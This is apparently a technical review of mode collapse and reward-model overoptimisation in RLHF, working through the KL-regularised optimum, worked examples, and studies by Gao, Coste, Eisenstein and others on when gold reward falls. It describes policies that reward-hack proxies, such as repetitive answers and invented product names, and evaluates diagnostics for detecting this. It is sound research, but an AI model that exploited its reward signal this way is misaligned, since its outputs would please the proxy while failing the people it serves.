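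The reward model scored the two answers almost equally. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the vinegar answer's lead of 0.1 points predicts that people would choose it 52.5% of the time. A low $\beta$ still made the vinegar answer nearly certain. With $\beta=1$, its share would have risen only from 60% to 62%. The outcome doesn't depend much on which answer the reference model favoured. If baking soda had received the accidental 0.1-point lead instead, its share would have gone from 40% to 99.0% at the same low $\beta$.

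Strictly speaking, this is reward-model exploitation, because the policy gains an average of 0.04 points of proxy reward from an error. The exploitation is harmless, though, and the collapse would look the same without it. Suppose vinegar really is better by 0.1 points, or suppose it ruins the fabric and is worse by 5 points while the proxy still scores it 0.1 higher. The gold reward stays level in the original case, rises slightly in the second and falls sharply in the third. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the same in all three, because its formula uses the reference model, the proxy and $\beta$ but not the gold reward. Every measure of concentration is therefore the same too.

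*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses ranking to identify reward hacking, which arises when the proxy ranks a worse output above a better one. If the proxy ranks the two correctly, it is reliable for that pair. Checking whether it has done so requires reading the answers and knowing enough about the subject to judge them.

### Does the objective specify a collapsed policy?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that successful training causes the loss of diversity. They say common settings define a target $\pi^*$ that is already concentrated, so even an ideal optimiser with unlimited computing power would produce a collapsed policy. They conclude in the conference abstract that the objective causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

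When rewards vary, the argument is hard to dispute. The paper describes $\beta=0.001$ as commonly used. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output by $e^{100}$, a 44-digit number. Raising $\beta$ would help, but Lanchantin and colleagues observe that developers can't raise it freely, because a heavy penalty also keeps the policy close to a reference model that people like less.

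*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims to prove the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof shows that $\pi^*$ gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does, which rules out collapse only in a very weak sense. In the coffee example with $\beta=0.001$, baking soda keeps a probability of about $10^{-44}$, which is too small for that answer ever to be sampled in practice.

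Replacing the penalty with the *forward* KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, sounds like a remedy, because it penalises the policy heavily for abandoning anything the reference model does. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this case too:

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula no longer contains an exponential, and the outputs are less concentrated. At $\beta=0.02$, vinegar gets 93%, compared with 99.6% under the ordinary penalty. But the forward penalty also gives vinegar 99.6% at $\beta=0.001$, so collapse still happens, only at a smaller $\beta$.

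Lowering $\beta$ can make a policy more diverse before making it narrower. In one of the paper's simulations, an output with a reward of 0.75 is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as another output with a reward of 1. The ratio formula predicts that the two become equally likely at $\beta\approx 0.13$. As $\beta$ falls towards that value, the policy becomes more balanced between them. Below it, the higher-scoring output increasingly dominates. Measured diversity would therefore rise at first during such a run.

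Whether equal rewards lead to collapse is more debatable. If two answers both score 1, their reward difference is zero, so $\pi^*$ keeps them in the same ratio as the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of the objective, because they call a policy diverse only if *all* high-reward outputs have a high probability, and a correct but unusual answer stays less likely than a correct and common one. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* defines collapse relative to a baseline, and by that definition nothing has collapsed, because the variety among correct answers is the same as before training.

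So the objective alone cannot explain why variety among equally rewarded answers shrinks during training. In one of their own experiments, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single digit. Unless the starting model almost never gave the other digit, the target would have kept both, so something in the training process must have removed the other one.

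### Collapse along the way

Sinha and colleagues study the path of training instead of its end point. In their simplified model, the policy chooses among a fixed list of outcomes. Each outcome $i$ has an adjustable number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability $p_i$. Training raises the expected reward by gradient ascent on the logits, in infinitely small steps. The advantage $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the policy's current average reward. The odds between two outcomes then change at the rate

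$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by the probability of that outcome. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one therefore gains faster and becomes even more common.

Take a question with two correct answers, which earn a reward of 1, and one wrong answer, which earns 0. The policy starts by giving the correct answers 30% and 20% of the time. Solving the equation exactly gives:

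| Wrong answer | More common correct answer | Less common correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1% | 82% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |

Even though the reward here contains no error, one correct answer largely replaces the other. The ratio between them rises from 1.5 to nearly 13, whereas it would stay at 1.5 in the target under a KL penalty. This mechanism can therefore cause collapse even when the target is not collapsed, and it might explain the single-digit runs.

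Sinha and colleagues' theorem does not support their claim that such collapse is inevitable regardless of the optimisation algorithm, entropy bonuses and KL regularisation. If all outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the odds between outcomes do not change. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum has finite odds between any two outcomes. They write elsewhere in the paper that a KL penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. The algorithm also matters, because the extra factor $p_i$ comes from ordinary gradient ascent on logits. The natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each logit affects the probabilities, changes each logit in proportion to $a_i$ alone, so the two correct answers would stay at 3 to 2 throughout.

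A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes mode collapse to the update rather than the objective. In its example, eating pizza earns a reward of 10, and wireheading, in which the system tampers with its own reward, earns 100. Standard updates increase the logit for wireheading without limit, even after the policy has tried both options and their rewards are known. The post proposes a different update, ACTDE, under which the logit stops growing.

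Given these results, we should expect more runs in the upper right cell of the table, where outputs are concentrated and the gold reward isn't falling. The results also suggest that the number of such runs will vary between algorithms, so a threshold for "too concentrated" that works for one training method may not work for another. Both papers propose corrections, which rescale the rewards or divide them by each outcome's probability, and experiments with checkable answers have tested them.

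### When the reward is right or wrong, with nothing in between

Many training runs now use a checker that gives 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. Dymetman applies the formula for $\pi^*$ to this case and shows that optimisation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ without changing the proportions among correct answers. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, getting to 90% takes $\beta\approx0.23$, and if it is right half the time, $\beta\approx0.45$ is enough. The same $\beta$ can therefore produce very different accuracy in different models. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear and the policy becomes the reference model restricted to its correct answers. Dymetman calls this the *filtered model* and treats it as the ideal result. GX-Chen and colleagues regard the same distribution as collapsed whenever the reference model gives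 one correct answer much more probability than the others. They agree on the mathematics but differ on whether a policy should keep the reference model's proportions or even them out.

In practice, policies often end up far narrower than the filtered model. Dymetman's explanation is that a language model may be unable to represent the filtered model, which produces every correct answer in its original proportion. Doing so requires coordination between distant parts of the text, and for some checkers it is provably impossible for standard models. Producing one memorised answer is easy, because the model only has to make the right token likely at each step. When the policy can't match the filtered model, strong optimisation pressure concentrates it on a few outputs that are reliably correct.

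In a small example, the outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the reference model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last.

| $1/\beta$ | Entropy (nats) | What the trained policy writes |
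|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 in 37% of cases, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. Dymetman also computed the policy of this restricted type that is closest to the filtered model in forward KL divergence. That policy is much more varied than the collapsed one, which he takes as evidence that the collapse was avoidable. But it gives a correct sequence only 39% of the time, so anyone who cares about correct answers has reason to prefer the collapsed policy.

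The policy's limits also don't explain the last part of the collapse, from three sequences to one. A policy that picks the first token at random and then copies it twice needs only the previous token, and its output is always correct. It can produce 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions, which gives it a lower KL divergence than a policy that produces only 000. Its value of $J$ is therefore higher at every $\beta$, but gradient ascent failed to find it. Dymetman reports a similar failure when the policy can see both earlier tokens. The policy can then represent the filtered model, but it still collapses when trained with a low $\beta$ from the start. Training with a moderate $\beta$ first makes the collapse much less severe.

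Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, for large models. A modern language model can use thousands of tokens of context, so its limits are very different from those in the example. Large models seem more likely to share the example's failure to find the better policy, since they also train by gradient methods from a single starting point.

### Collapse and reward error as separate faults

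Korbak proposes treating language model alignment as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, human preferences as the evidence, and the trained policy as the posterior. In the formula for $\pi^*$, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood. Korbak discusses *distribution collapse* in standard reinforcement learning, which has no KL penalty and so no prior. In this view, collapse is a separate fault from reward misspecification, because leaving out the prior produces a collapsed policy even when the evidence is sound. A posterior based on false evidence is wrong even if it is broad.

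The separation is useful, but a KL penalty doesn't remove collapse, because $\beta$ sets how much the evidence counts. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.02 has the same effect as observing the same evidence fifty times. In the coffee example, a slight and possibly accidental preference for vinegar counted as if fifty independent studies had confirmed it.

The two faults can also occur together if the reward itself favours concentration. Zhang and co-authors argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that annotators prefer typical text, and that the reward learned from their judgements passes this preference on to the policy. One can model such a preference by adding a multiple of the reference model's log-probability to the gold reward $g$, so that $r(y)=g(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

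$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{g(y)/\beta}$$

The preference for typical text raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely outputs to likely ones. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) states more generally that adding such a term to the reward is equivalent to changing the reference model's temperature. This temperature applies to whole outputs, whereas the usual sampling temperature applies to one token at a time.

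Even a slight preference for typical answers can concentrate outputs. In the example of the two stain removers at 60% and 40%, with equal gold rewards and no accidental error, setting $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.02$ gives an exponent of 6. The odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5^6\approx11.4$, and vinegar's share rises to 92%. The reward difference is only 0.04 points, which corresponds to annotators choosing the more typical answer 51% of the time. The policy no longer keeps the reference model's proportions for equally good answers, as it did when the rewards were exactly tied.

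Whether a preference for typical text is an error depends on what the gold reward is meant to measure. If readers find familiar phrasing clearer, rewarding it is correct for each answer considered alone, and new human ratings would confirm this. The lack of variety becomes visible only when someone compares many answers.

### A phrase that people like in moderation

Hoarding needs a different example, because it concerns how often a feature occurs and not which output wins. Suppose the reference model uses a reassuring phrase such as "you've got this" 0.1 times per answer on average. Let the number of occurrences, $k$, follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events:

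$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(k)=e^{-0.1}\,\frac{0.1^k}{k!}$$

The proxy adds $w$ points for every occurrence. The optimum multiplies the probability of each $k$ by $e^{wk/\beta}$, and since $0.1^k e^{wk/\beta}=(0.1\,e^{w/\beta})^k$, the result is again a Poisson distribution, with mean

$$m=0.1\,e^{w/\beta}$$

For two Poisson distributions with means $m$ and 0.1, the KL divergence is $m\log(m/0.1)-m+0.1$.

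Readers like some reassurance but tire of it. Let the gold reward be $k-0.2k^2$, where $k$ is the number of times reassurance occurs. The first occurrence adds 0.8 points, the second adds 0.4, the third adds nothing, and each one after that lowers the reward. The expected gold reward is $0.8m-0.2m^2$.

| $w/\beta$ | Mean count | Answers with the phrase | Standard deviation of count | KL (nats) | Expected gold reward |
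|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 2.01 | 87% | 1.42 | 4.1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 5.46 | 99.6% | 2.34 | 16.5 | −1.59 |

People do like the phrase that the proxy rewards, so optimisation initially raises the gold reward tenfold. The gold reward peaks when the phrase's mean count is 2, almost exactly at $w/\beta=3$, and is back to its starting value by $w/\beta=3.66$.

Measuring diversity from the counts would be misleading here. The standard deviation of the count rises from 0.32 to 2.34 and its entropy from 0.33 to 2.25 nats, so by these measures the answers become more varied throughout, including while they get much worse. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean drops instead, from 3.2 to 0.4, but it declines steadily, with no visible change when the gold reward starts to fall.

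The share of answers that contain the phrase detects hoarding but doesn't show when it becomes harmful. The share rises by 77 percentage points while quality is improving and by only 13 while quality is falling, so stopping training when it reaches 50% would end training well before its best point. The mean count keeps growing, but choosing a threshold for it requires knowing that readers tire of the phrase after two or three uses, and that knowledge is part of the gold reward.

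A general result from Dymetman explains why hoarding can accelerate. As $1/\beta$ increases, the average proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward under the current policy. In the coffee example, this variance shrinks as vinegar takes over, so further optimisation soon gains almost nothing. In the phrase example, the variance grows with the mean count, so each equal increase in $1/\beta$ gains more reward than the last. The phrase example leaves out limits that would eventually slow this growth. Real answers have a limited length, and a real reward model may stop adding points after several repetitions.

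### How little divergence an exploit needs

A policy can seriously exploit the reward model even when its KL divergence from the reference model is small. A small divergence does limit how rare an output can be under the reference model and still dominate the policy. If a set of outputs has total probability $q$ under the reference model, a policy that produces only those outputs has a KL divergence of at least $-\log q$. This minimum is 4.6 nats for outputs that make up 1% of the reference model's answers, but only 0.69 nats for flawed outputs that the reference model already produces half the time. The policy that used the reassuring phrase twice per answer had a divergence of 4.1 nats and was ten times better than the reference model, so a limit on divergence strict enough to stop the flaw would also have ruled out the improvement.

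Wahi points out that a policy needs only a small change to reach an exploit close to its starting point. Best-of-n selection illustrates this. Suppose 1% of the reference model's outputs contain the exploit and the proxy ranks them above all others. A batch of 300 draws then has a 95% chance of including at least one such output, and the selection returns it. Wahi's upper bound, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, limits the divergence from the reference model to about 4.7 nats.

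Averaging over prompts can hide even more. Suppose the policy has learned to always answer one kind of question with an exploit that the reference model produced one time in a thousand. The divergence on those questions is 6.9 nats. If they make up 2% of all prompts and nothing else has changed, the average is 0.14 nats. Average diversity would also barely change, even though the policy has collapsed completely on the affected questions.

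The size of the reward model's worst errors matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate reward errors that are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Such errors can make $Z$ infinite in the derivation of $\pi^*$, in which case no optimum exists. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of the reference policy's outputs is worthless but overrated by 1,000 points, and that the trained policy moves 1% of its probability onto such outputs. The average proxy reward rises by about 10 points, while the KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08 nats. The other 99% of the policy's outputs are as varied as before, so a general measure of diversity would barely change.

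## Controlled experiments with a gold reward

To place a stage of training in the left or right column of the table, we need to know whether the gold reward was falling at the time. Experiments that use a large reward model as the gold reward show fairly precisely when it peaks, but few of them measured whether outputs had narrowed by then.

### A large reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced a design in which proxy reward models are trained on labels from a gold reward model. They generated pairs of answers with a policy they had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. To make the results comparable, the researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

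Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want. If the gold model overrates flattery, for example, the gold reward won't fall as answers become more flattering.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Let $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ be the policy's distance from the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that one formula describes the gold reward under best-of-n selection and another describes it under reinforcement learning:

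$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the decline term counteracts that rise. Both coefficients depend on the proxy, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The decline term grows more slowly under reinforcement learning because it contains $\log d$ where the best-of-n formula has $d$.

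Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $\alpha-2\beta d=0$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0$.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

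A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

The gain in gold reward falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n selection and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection rarely gets that far. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws per prompt, while losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion.

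Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where it has an infinite slope, but a version without this defect extrapolated substantially worse.

Larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changes with proxy size under reinforcement learning, so the peak comes later and is higher. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats. Training a new proxy on fresh labels during the run should also delay the peak. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances covered in $k$ rounds add up, $\log d$ becomes $\log(d/k)$ and the peak distance is $k$ times as large. Policy size made little difference, since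 policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Observing the policy alone may therefore not be enough to stop a run before its peak without knowing about the proxy.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting outputs with a higher proxy reward then raises the expected gold reward by a fixed share of the increase:

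$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, the gold reward rises by half a point for every point gained on the proxy. The gold reward lags behind the proxy but never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. They mention that optimised policies in their other experiments did write very long answers where short ones would have been better. The reassuring phrase that people liked in moderation became a problem for the same reason.

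### What these experiments recorded about outputs

Gao and colleagues recorded no measure of diversity or repetition. Their reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, except when they studied the penalty itself, and theory predicts the most severe narrowing without one. The runs probably did narrow, but the published scores cannot show by how much or whether it happened before the peak.

The paper prints sample answers to one riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 draws by proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), which was wrong but had no stock phrase or other obvious sign of hoarding. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The gold score for a single question is too erratic to show a trend, but the tornado answer shows that a proxy can overrate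 an output that isn't repetitive.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* looks at one feature, length. With GPT-4's preferences used as the gold reward, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models, and models trained to stay closer to the reference, relied more on length. The paper reports that adding a length correction to the training objective did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. This suggests that the policies also exploited traits other than length.

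Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their main proxies had 44 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences served as the gold model. Human annotators often disagree, so in some experiments they also reversed a quarter of the labels. They then trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores $r_1,\dots,r_5$ in three ways. One took the mean and another took the lowest score. The third subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the mean $\bar r$:

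$$r_{\text{UWO}}=\bar r-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement among the proxies eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-n selection, at least up to 12,500 draws. With reinforcement learning, both methods also needed a small KL penalty weight of 0.01. A policy trained on a single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, which noticeably reduced its gold reward.

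Coste and colleagues logged disagreement among the proxies but not diversity among the outputs, and their evidence about repetition comes from sample answers. They describe the answers of policies trained by reinforcement learning on a single proxy as "very long and highly repetitive" and call them clear cases of overoptimisation. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one such policy named the right one, then used the word "hub" or "hubs" twelve times and wrote four times that the airport was a popular destination for travellers from around the world. This is hoarding within a single output, and the gold reward fell in runs of this kind.

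The samples from healthier runs weaken the connection, however. When asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the policy trained with a penalty for disagreement used the phrase "access the data quickly and easily" four times, even though the method had prevented overoptimisation. A check for repeated phrases would have flagged both policies. One answer from each is little evidence of how often this would happen, and all the samples come from the end of training, so they can't show whether repetition began before or after the gold reward peaked.

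Disagreement among the proxies looks more promising as a diagnostic. With noisy labels, it increased about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean score, but only about 20% when the reward included the penalty. The second figure isn't independent evidence, though, because the penalty directly discouraged disagreement. The proxies' accuracy on held-out comparisons was not a useful diagnostic. In one group of five, the proxy with the highest validation loss was the only one that did not lead to overoptimisation.

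### Errors that all the proxies share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data instead of the synthetic labels used by Gao's and Coste's teams, and were less optimistic about ensembles. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. They evaluated the optimised policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data. Since that model might have the same faults as the proxies, they also prompted PaLM-2-Large, which had not been trained on the preference data, to choose between answers.

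The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. The 25 smallest averaged 65.8% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 outputs, they gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time. Their rankings also diverged further as reinforcement learning went on. Much of what a policy gains from one reward model is therefore specific to that model, and an ensemble can average it out, especially if its members differ in their pretraining.

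All the ensemble members shared other errors, and these are the ones that resemble hoarding. Eisenstein and colleagues report that policies wrote overly short summaries when trained for factual accuracy and overly long ones when trained for summary quality. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, every reward model in an ensemble gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that did not address the request.

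A diagnostic based on disagreement will miss such cases, because the proxies agree. Reward models trained on the same annotators' choices are likely to favour the same traits, so the most widespread kinds of hoarding may cause the least disagreement. Later work has often tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need, for example by giving one shared model several output layers, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes. Members of such an ensemble have the same pretraining, so they should be even more likely to share errors.

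The opposite effects on length are also a problem for simple alarms. An alarm for growing length would have caught the policies trained for quality but missed those trained for accuracy. An alarm for any change in length would catch both, but it would also flag policies that had learned to write at a better length.

### Better scores with less variety

The overoptimisation studies measured quality carefully but barely measured diversity. Other research has measured diversity before and after post-training, without tracking the gold reward during training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of RLHF from that of the supervised fine-tuning that precedes it. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reports that, in their study, diversity held up through supervised fine-tuning and dropped markedly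 after RLHF. Lanchantin and colleagues cite the same study as finding that this kind of training improves generalisation, or performance on inputs unlike those in training.

Results for the Olmo 3 models follow the same pattern. Karouzos and colleagues found that win rates on news summaries, as scored by the judge model, rose from 26–48% for the base model to 83–95% for the fully trained versions, while average diversity across 15 tasks fell. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept more of the base model's diversity but were much less accurate on maths problems.

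In these comparisons, the model with less varied outputs was usually the better one, so an alarm based on low diversity would have flagged the improved models but not the base model. The comparisons do not rule out overoptimisation, because a finished model can be past its peak and still much better than its starting point. In the example with the reassuring phrase, the gold reward could fall far below its maximum and remain well above its starting value. Detecting the fall would require scores from intermediate stages.

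### Repetition and judge scores in the same runs

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) recorded repetition and quality together at successive stages. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and answered 64 prompts from a public set of assistant conversations. Two judge models replaced the gold reward, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the primary judge) and GPT-4o mini. Each scored every answer for helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana also logged the proxy reward, KL divergence, answer length, distinct-n and 3-gram repetition.

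The unit of analysis was a transition, the change in the policy's answer to one prompt from one saved checkpoint to the next. Thirty pairs of checkpoints and 64 prompts gave 1,920 transitions. Abahana classed a transition as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose and the primary judge's score fell. In one example, the policy first recommended H&R Block and TurboTax for preparing a tax return, and a later checkpoint recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose by 0.18 points, while one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4. The later answer is worse because it invents products, which a count of repeated phrases would not detect.

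Reward hacking was most common under what Abahana calls aggressive PPO, which had no KL penalty, with 37 cases in 256 transitions (14.45%). The rate was 9.4% with a KL penalty weight of 0.03 and 0.8% with weights of 0.01 and 0.005. Models trained by DPO or supervised fine-tuning showed no cases. Subtracting a penalty for the reward model's uncertainty lowered the rate under aggressive PPO to about 11%, but the confidence interval for the reduction included zero.

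The full counts for aggressive PPO are less alarming than the percentage:

| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy reward rose** | 26 | 37 |
| **Proxy reward fell** | 30 | 27 |

In the other 136 transitions, at least one of the scores stayed the same. If the proxy and the judge had moved independently, the same row and column totals would give about 34 cases of reward hacking, so the observed 37 could easily be chance. Pooling all the settings gives 127 cases against an expected 115, a somewhat clearer excess. Still, in most of these cases, the two noisy scores may have moved in opposite directions by chance rather than because of exploitation. Four checkpoint averages met the definition, but none did once changes of less than 0.2 judge points were ignored.

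Abahana then tested whether measurements taken before a transition could predict reward hacking. A logistic regression trained on a random 70% of the transitions reached an AUC of 0.821 on the remaining 30%. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The regression identified 79% of the reward-hacking cases, but its precision was only 16.7%, compared with 6.6% for flagging transitions at random. In the test set of 576 transitions, the regression's results correspond to about 180 flagged transitions, 30 of them correct, and 8 missed cases.

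The coefficients do not support the idea that repetition gives early warning. With the other measurements held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in 3-gram repetition lowered the predicted odds of reward hacking by about 29%. A similar increase in distinct-1, the share of different words in an answer, raised the odds by 56%, while an increase in distinct-2 lowered them by 25%. These measures overlap so much that the sign of any one coefficient is unreliable, and Abahana warns against interpreting the coefficients as causal. The published results also do not include a model without the diversity measures, so they do not show whether those measures improved the prediction.

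The strongest predictor was a high earlier score from the primary judge, and a low earlier proxy reward also raised the predicted odds. *Regression to the mean* would produce this pattern. Suppose a policy isn't changing, and the judge's score and the proxy reward for each prompt fluctuate around fixed averages. After a checkpoint where the judge's score was unusually high and the proxy reward unusually low, the score will probably fall and the reward rise, which the definition would count as reward hacking.

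The random split is another reason for doubt, because transitions from the same run, and even from the same prompt, can appear in both the training and test sets. The predictor may therefore have learned to recognise which runs had high rates of reward hacking. Ranking all 1,920 transitions only by the overall reward-hacking rate for their training setting already gives an AUC of about 0.75. The predictor's result comes from one collection of stored outputs, without repeated training runs or human ratings, so it does not show that the predictor would work on a new run.

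### How to test a diagnostic against the gold reward

A high correlation between diversity and the gold reward within a run is weak evidence that one tracks the other. Two quantities that both drift during training will usually be correlated, even if they have nothing to do with each other.

Two invented runs with proxies of different quality show how misleading this can be. In both runs, the gold reward follows the formula for reinforcement learning with $\alpha=1$, with $\beta=0.5$ for the worse proxy and $\beta=0.4$ for the better one. Also in both runs, the number of distinct kinds of output starts at 20 and falls by two for every unit of distance $d$.

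| KL (nats) | Kinds of output, both runs | Gold reward, worse proxy | Gold reward, better proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 14 | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 12 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| 36 | 8 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| 49 | 6 | 0.19 | 1.55 |
| 64 | 4 | −0.32 | 1.35 |

Diversity follows the same path in both runs and contains no information about the proxy's errors. Across the eight stages, its correlation with gold reward is +0.85 with the worse proxy and −0.33 with the better one. A researcher who had only the run with the worse proxy might conclude that collapse is an excellent warning sign. Even within that run, the correlation changes sign, from −0.92 over the first three stages to +0.98 over the last six.

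Comparing different runs at the same KL divergence avoids this problem. Let $g_i(d)$ be the gold reward of run $i$ at distance $d$, and $V_i(d)$ the diversity of its outputs. One can then fit

$$g_i(d)=a(d)+b\,V_i(d)+\varepsilon_i(d)$$

with a separate baseline $a(d)$ for each distance. The baseline absorbs whatever all the runs have in common at that distance, and $\varepsilon_i(d)$ is the remaining error. A positive $b$ means that among runs that have moved equally far, the less varied ones tend to have a lower gold reward. In the invented example, diversity never differs between the runs at equal KL, so it cannot explain why one proxy leads to better results. The runs should use the same optimisation method, because KL divergence isn't comparable between methods. They also need proxies of different quality, or the gold reward will vary too little at each distance.

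The other test is whether the diagnostic can predict the fall in gold reward before it happens. A researcher chooses a threshold on some runs, applies it unchanged to new ones, and compares the gold reward at the moment of the alarm with the highest value the run ever reaches. An alarm at 14 kinds of output, chosen because it works well for the worse proxy, would stop the better run at a gold reward of 1.68, compared with a peak of 1.79. Stopping every run at a KL divergence of 9 nats would do exactly as well. A diagnostic is useful only if it beats such simple rules, which need only the KL divergence or the number of training steps.

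In both tests, the number of independent observations is the number of runs, because checkpoints from one run are successive versions of the same policy. With ten independent pairs of runs matched for KL, a diagnostic that was no better than chance would identify the worse run in at least nine pairs about 1% of the time. Few experiments with language models include that many runs.

A synthetic gold model also lets researchers train a second policy directly on the gold reward as a control, then compare its diversity with that of the proxy-trained policy at the same KL divergence. The proxy's errors cannot cause any narrowing in the control. If the proxy-trained policy narrows no more than the control, its narrowing is not evidence of exploitation. The same tests apply to measures of outliers in a reward model's internal representations, and to entropy when training rewards correct answers.

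### Training for variety at the same proxy reward

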